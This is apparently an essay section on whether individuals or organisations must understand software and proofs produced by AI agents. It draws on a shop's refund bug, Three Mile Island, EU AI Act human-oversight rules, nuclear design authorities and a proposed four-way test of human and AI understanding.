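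The three remaining rationales are weaker than they may look as reasons for somebody to understand a particular proof. The residents have to understand the consequences of each plan, but not how the forecasts work. Curiosity is a good reason to study the Riemann proof, but it does not oblige anyone to. Reflective agency is the strongest reason in mathematics, because people who see why a result holds can better choose the next question. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* likewise calls expert knowledge essential for posing significant new research questions. Even this reason requires only that some mathematicians understand the important ideas, possibly years after the proof is complete.

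### Why engineered systems are different

A payment program could have a proof too. Suppose the shop's agent proves in Lean that the program repeats any request the bank has not confirmed within thirty seconds. The proof is correct, and customers still get double refunds, because the shop wanted something else: one refund for each return. Proving that requires an assumption about the bank:

(the program repeats unconfirmed requests after thirty seconds) and (the bank pays a repeated request only once) ⇒ (each customer gets one refund)

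Lean can check that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not whether the bank behaves as assumed. When the shop moves to a bank that ignores request numbers, the assumption becomes false. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to the shop's refunds. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not stop applying in this way, because the prime numbers do not change.

The shop's specification is also incomplete in ways that nobody has noticed. An agent could prove that the refunds program and the stock program each meet their specification, and the shop would still sell the broken kettle that a customer had kept. The two makers of the *Royal Majesty*'s equipment could likewise have proved that the receiver and the autopilot each met their specification, and the ship would still have run onto the shoal. A shop may change its refund rules every month, which leaves far less time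 to examine them than the more than 160 years mathematicians have had to examine the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

Engineers prove only part of what they want a program to do. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging website written entirely in Lean. Lean checks proofs of a few of the website's properties every time the code builds, but two suites of ordinary tests define what the website has to do. The tests send requests to the website and click through its pages, so they cover only the cases their writers thought of.

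Some software is closer to mathematics because its specification is short and unlikely to change. Con-leche, for example, must accept only sound proofs. Programs that sort lists or encrypt messages are similar, and a person can often rely on a checked proof of them without understanding the code. This is harder when a program has to deal with banks, customers or conditions at sea.

An AI agent could also help there by reading the new bank's manual, detecting that the assumption no longer holds and repairing the program before the shop switches. It would need access to the manual and information about the shop's priorities, for example that a double refund is worse than a slow one. People have to set those priorities, which falls under reflective agency and collective governance. Whether people also have to understand the repair depends on how reliably agents find assumptions that nobody wrote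 down, which a proof checker cannot measure.

Zhu and colleagues suggest putting an agent's verified fix into use at once, so that repairs don't have to wait until somebody understands them. Meanwhile, an engineer reconstructs the fault in a separate copy of the system and tests other possible repairs. The engineer must then show that they understand the current version before the next decision that depends on it. In the shop, the fix could stop the double refunds tonight, and an engineer would have until the next change of bank to learn what caused them.

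## Whether the standard should be set for individuals or organisations

If the shop uses its agent's repair tonight, it still has to decide who must understand the repair before the shop next changes banks. An individual standard would require a particular person to understand it, such as the engineer who approves changes to payments. An organisational standard would require the shop to have and maintain that understanding, but the shop could divide it among the staff in any way.

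### The argument for a person who understands

The case for the individual standard runs as follows:

1. Someone must answer for what the payment system does.
2. To answer for a system, one must be able to foresee what it may do, explain what it has done and correct it.
3. Foreseeing, explaining and correcting require understanding the system.
4. Only persons can answer for anything.
5. So some person must understand the payment system.

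Few people deny that someone must be accountable when a system fails, but the obvious person may be the wrong one. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically and the backup system started, but someone had left the backup system's valves closed after a test two days earlier. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. Nothing in the control room showed that the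 backup valves were closed, and the operators had to infer the amount of cooling water from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

Newspapers blamed the Three Mile Island accident on human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the organisation, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish points out that managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and that designers had left the operators without readings they needed.

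An engineer who approves dozens of an agent's changes a day could end up in the operators' position. A rule requiring the engineer to understand the system would not give them the time to study it or the authority to refuse a change. But the same rule could protect the engineer if the shop, not the engineer, were in violation whenever the engineer was asked to approve a change without the means to understand it.

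Foreseeing, explaining and correcting a fault also require different amounts of understanding. An engineer can stop the payment program with one command, or restore last week's version, without knowing why refunds go out twice. Explaining the fault requires all three facts about the wait, the bank's delay and the request numbers. To foresee it, someone must connect those facts before anything goes wrong.

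Peters argued that people can be responsible for a system whose inner workings they cannot follow. Zhu and colleagues add that ignorance does not necessarily excuse an organisation that was obliged to obtain the knowledge. On this view, the shop must understand its payment system because it is responsible for it. What each person needs to understand then depends on their responsibilities. The manager who deals with complaints has to know when a double refund can happen, but not how the program counts seconds.

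#### Whether a company can answer

The weakest premise is that only people can be held responsible. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. But a prosecution of the company for manslaughter failed in 1990, because English law required proof that a person senior enough to represent the company was guilty, and the evidence against the individuals was not strong enough.

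The philosopher Philip Pettit uses this case to argue that a company can be responsible in its own right. To be responsible, in his account, a company must face a choice between better and worse options, be able to judge them on the evidence, and have enough control to act on its judgement. If only individuals could be responsible, people could organise a company so that it did great harm while nobody in it was seriously at fault. Under a British law passed in 2007, courts can convict an organisation of manslaughter over gross failures in how its senior managers ran or organised its activities.

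A court can fine a company without deciding whether it has a mind, but a company can't go to prison or feel remorse, and it can answer a customer or a court only through people. Those people need to be able to get the explanation from colleagues who have it, but they don't need to understand the whole system themselves.

#### Every part and someone

Even if only persons could answer, different persons could answer for different parts. The argument therefore runs together two claims. Let x stand for a person and p for a part of the system:

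- Someone understands every part: there is an x such that, for every p, x understands p.
- Every part is understood by someone: for every p, there is an x such that x understands p.

The individual standard requires one person who understands every part, but the premises support only the weaker claim that each part has someone who understands it. The shop's six engineers already meet that weaker standard, but the shop will still sell the broken kettle because nobody understands how refunds affect stock. The standard must therefore also require someone to understand each interface, and even then everyone could miss a fault that involves three subsystems.

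A defender of the individual standard can reply that someone who has all the facts in mind is the most likely to connect them. That is a good reason to want such a person wherever the system is small enough. In a larger system, one person may still understand the outline. The navigator on the *Palau*, for example, knew how the whole procedure fitted together but did not take every reading.

### Four standards

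The shop has more than two options. These four standards ask progressively less of people:

| Standard | What it permits | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One person understands the whole | Systems small enough for one person to learn and keep up with | That person is away, resigns or is mistaken, and nobody else can tell |
| People cover the parts and interfaces between them, and know who knows what | Systems too large for any one person, if the staff can keep pace with changes | Faults that involve three or more parts, experts who keep quiet, an outdated idea of who knows what |
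| People can answer with AI help | Programs that nobody has studied | Wrong answers that people cannot recognise, questions that nobody asks, loss of the AI model |
| Results are only verified | Anything that passes its tests or has a checked proof | Requirements that nobody wrote down, assumptions that stop being true |

If the shop moves to a bank that ignores request numbers, an engineer who understands the whole system should see at once that the double refunds could return, provided the shop asks before signing the contract. If the knowledge is divided, the engineer who covers the interface between the program and the bank has to compare what colleagues know about each. With AI help, someone has to ask the agent whether the double refunds could return, and the shop could make that question a routine step in changing suppliers. If the shop relies on verification alone, its tests may imitate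 the old bank, in which case they will pass and customers will receive two refunds.

This standard depends on what "answer with AI help" means. An engineer who pastes a customer's question into an agent and forwards the reply has in a sense answered it, but anyone else at the company could do the same. A useful version of the standard would require people to explain the reply in their own words, apply it to a changed case and say what evidence would show it to be wrong. Without that requirement, people could meet the standard with little more understanding than they need for verification.

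The shop can choose different standards for different tasks. Verification may be enough for the routine that prints dates, because the requirement is simple and a mistake is easy to see and undo. Refunds depend on banks and changing rules, and a mistake costs money, so they justify at least divided understanding. The shop should test its programs whichever standard it chooses, since people who understand a program can still overlook a misplaced minus sign.

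### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets a mild standard for individuals in the case of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring and education. A program that only sends refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

*Article 14*, published online by the European Commission, requires companies that supply high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Overseers must also be able to watch for faults, interpret the output correctly, remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop the system. Organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

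These duties concern individuals, but they don't require anyone to understand every part of a system. The overseer of a program that ranks job applicants might need to know that it does badly with foreign qualifications, but not how it calculates a score. The supplier has to enable this understanding "as appropriate and proportionate", so people can disagree about how much is enough.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This protects against one person's mistake, but both people could confirm the match without knowing how the system found it.

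As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2026 as the original starting date for the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national arrangements for checking compliance. Most systems in use by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

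The same regulation relaxed a broader duty about staff knowledge. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy", but now they have to take measures to support its development.

Authorities have also not settled how they will check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether overseers are effective. A checklist can confirm that an overseer attended a course and has a stop button. Someone has to plant faults and watch to find out whether the overseer would notice one in time to press the button. The power to stop a system addresses part of Elish's concern, but an overseer with too many cases and too little time could still take the blame for missing a fault.

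### Design authorities and intelligent customers

The nuclear industry has faced the problem of keeping an understanding of a plant for longer than any one person stays. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Implementation of the Design Authority Within a Nuclear Operating Organization* (2017), a plant operates for 40 years or more, which is probably longer than the careers of its staff and its designers' staff. To address this problem, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency proposed in *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (2003) that every operator should have a "design authority", a formally designated body responsible for knowing the plant's design.

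Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says in *Design Authority Capability* (2025) that a design authority needs "the capability to understand the totality of the design". ONR treats this as a capability of the organisation, which comes from the combined abilities of the people in its posts. An operator can spread the work over several departments, but one person must head the design authority and oversee all of it. The authority is independent of the people who run the plant, has access to the company's board, and can reject proposed design changes.

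ONR says a design authority must understand in detail why the design is as it is. It must also know the research behind the design, the design's limits, the calculations that support it and the assumptions made at every step. The shop would fail the first requirement because nobody there knows why the payment program waits thirty seconds.

Operators may leave specialised knowledge of some equipment to outside firms, but they can't hand over responsibility for the design as a whole. They have to remain what ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) calls an "intelligent customer". This means knowing when they need outside work, specifying it, supervising it and judging whether to accept it.

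In ONR's example, contractors prepare a plant's safety case, the reasoned argument that the plant is safe. The operator must be able to judge whether the contractors used the right method, data and assumptions, challenge their work, and lead the presentation of the argument, but it does not need to be able to do the detailed analysis itself. It therefore needs less understanding than the contractors, but more than someone who only checks that the report has arrived.

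Even under this organisational standard, ONR expects operators to identify the posts that carry these duties, train the people who hold them and arrange a formal handover when a postholder changes. Operators should also plan for losing a sole expert and for a supplier going out of business.

These documents guide inspectors, while the binding duties come from legislation and each site's licence conditions. They set out the regulator's view of good practice and do not compare plants with and without a design authority. ONR cites disasters to which decisions about contractors contributed, including the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England and the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Those cases show that using contractors badly is dangerous, but they do not show how many accidents the rules prevent.

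A company could treat AI agents as contractors and try to be an intelligent customer for their work. The shop would write down what it wants from the refunds program, have engineers question the agent's choices and reject changes that nobody can explain. But ONR expects a nuclear supplier to be contractually obliged to maintain its knowledge of the design and let the operator inspect it. The developer of the shop's AI model knows nothing about the payment program and may withdraw the model next year, so the shop itself would have to preserve the reasons for the program's design.

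The pace of change is different too. If agents propose hundreds of changes a week, a small design authority must slow them down or approve changes it has not understood. ONR lets the design authority's involvement vary with the importance of a change. The shop could similarly reserve close study for changes that affect money or cross an interface, though someone would have to identify them.

### Testing a handover

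ONR's formal handovers raise the question of how an organisation can tell that the new person or team has understood. Zhu and colleagues propose a pattern for this that they call distributed expertise with tested handover. The organisation first divides the necessary understanding among roles, records which roles depend on each other, and notes whom to turn to when a question goes beyond one role. Before relying on a handover, it asks the receiving group to:

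- find the relevant experts and combine what they know
- explain what the system covers
- apply the knowledge to a case
- identify the questions that remain open.

If the group can't do this, the old and new teams fill the gaps, update the records and check again. The organisation repeats the exercise when people leave or an assumption changes. Passing supports the transfer of responsibility, but someone with the authority still has to decide whether to approve it.

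Suppose the engineer who negotiated the shop's bank contract is about to leave. The engineer could easily hand over the contract and a folder of notes. In a tested handover, the remaining five would have to say what happens if the bank takes seventy seconds to confirm a refund, and whom they would ring if the bank stopped checking request numbers. They might also have to propose a change to the program while the departing engineer can still object. Proposing a change could reveal more than answering factual questions, as it did with the programmers who took over Naur's compiler.

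Handover checks take time, and people can pass them with rehearsed answers they don't understand. Zhu and colleagues also warn that records of what individuals know can become intrusive. They found partial precedents in customer service products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce, in which an AI agent passes a conversation to a person. The products supply the conversation's history or a summary, but their documentation doesn't describe any test of whether the person has understood it.

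Nobody has yet shown that the tested handover pattern works. Zhu and colleagues examined all their proposals on hypothetical cases, and for this one they gave only a short walkthrough in which a new team takes over an energy storage material. They did not measure what anyone understood, and they call for an evaluation with a real receiving team.

### A four-way test

The shop could find out which of the four standards it meets by putting the same questions to each engineer alone, the six engineers together without AI, the agent alone, and the engineers and agent together. A handover test checks whether a new group is ready, while this test would also show how much of the ability to answer depends on the people, the AI or their cooperation.

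A test might have twenty questions. Ten could ask for explanations, such as why some refunds arrive a day late, and ten could ask what would happen if something changed, such as the bank's delay or the rule for broken goods. Outside engineers could plant the faults and make the changes in a copy of the system, so that they know the correct answers. Everyone, including the agent, may consult the code and records, since the aim is not to test memory. The markers shouldn't know who gave which answer.

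The engineers answer alone first, then as a team, then with the agent, and nobody tells them the correct answers in between. They may improve simply by seeing the questions again. Including a few new questions in each round would show how large this effect is.

These invented scores out of 20 show possible patterns. The second column of numbers gives the number of questions that at least one engineer working alone answered correctly.

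| Pattern | Best engineer alone | At least one engineer alone | Team without AI | AI alone | All together | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 18 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 18 | One person can explain almost the whole system |
| Strong team | 8 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 18 | The engineers combine what they know |
| Strong AI | 6 | 9 | 10 | 18 | 18 | The AI supplies most of the answers |
| Strong combination | 7 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 18 | People and AI each supply something the other lacks |
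| Lost answers | 7 | 11 | 13 | 18 | 13 | People reject or ignore correct answers from the AI |
| Nobody | 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | Most of the system's behaviour is beyond them all |

If the pass mark is 16, only the shop with one expert meets the individual standard. The strong team meets the standard of divided understanding. Shops with a strong AI or a strong combination may meet the standard of answering with AI help. In the last two patterns, the people and AI together fall short, so the shop is relying on verification, regardless of what it promises in its policy document.

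The number of questions that at least one engineer got right alone is important for judging the team. In the strong-team pattern, a team that always picked the right answer from among its members' separate answers would score 13. The team scored 18, so the engineers together got at least five questions right that none of them had got right alone.

The same reasoning applies to the strong combination, which scored 18. Suppose the team and the AI each got 12 questions right alone, with nine questions in common. Between them they had answered 12 + 12 − 9 = 15 questions correctly, so working together produced at least three more correct answers. If the overlap were only six, they would have answered 18 correctly between them, and the combination's score could come entirely from choosing well between existing answers.

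With the strong AI agent, the shop needs a follow-up test. It can ask the engineers new variants of the questions they just answered with the agent's help, this time without the agent. Engineers who get most of these right have learned from the agent's explanations. If they get few right, they were passing on its answers, and the shop has little protection if the agent is wrong.

Small differences in score mean little, because a team that gets 80% of such questions right in the long run will score anywhere from 14 to 18 about 84% of the time, if the questions are independent. A team can also have a serious gap despite a good total, since one wrong answer about double refunds may matter more than five about the layout of emails. The shop should therefore set a separate requirement for the most dangerous questions. It should also repeat the test when an important engineer leaves or the model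 changes.

#### What the scores leave open

The scores show what the shop can do with and without certain people and tools, which is enough for many practical decisions. They can't show whether an AI understands anything, or whether a strong team's understanding belongs to the team or to its members.

The scores don't determine the pass mark either, because whether 16 out of 20 is acceptable depends on who bears the loss when an answer is wrong. Customers may reasonably want a higher mark than the shop does. A company could get full marks and still lie to its regulator, as Boeing's technical pilots did about MCAS.

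The most serious limitation is that someone has to think of the questions. Outside engineers and a different AI model could suggest some that the shop has missed, but they may share its blind spots. Even when the question is a good one, people can tell from being asked that there is something to explain. An officer on the *Royal Majesty* might well have answered correctly if an examiner had asked what would happen to the ship's track after the GPS antenna came loose, but nobody asked during the voyage.
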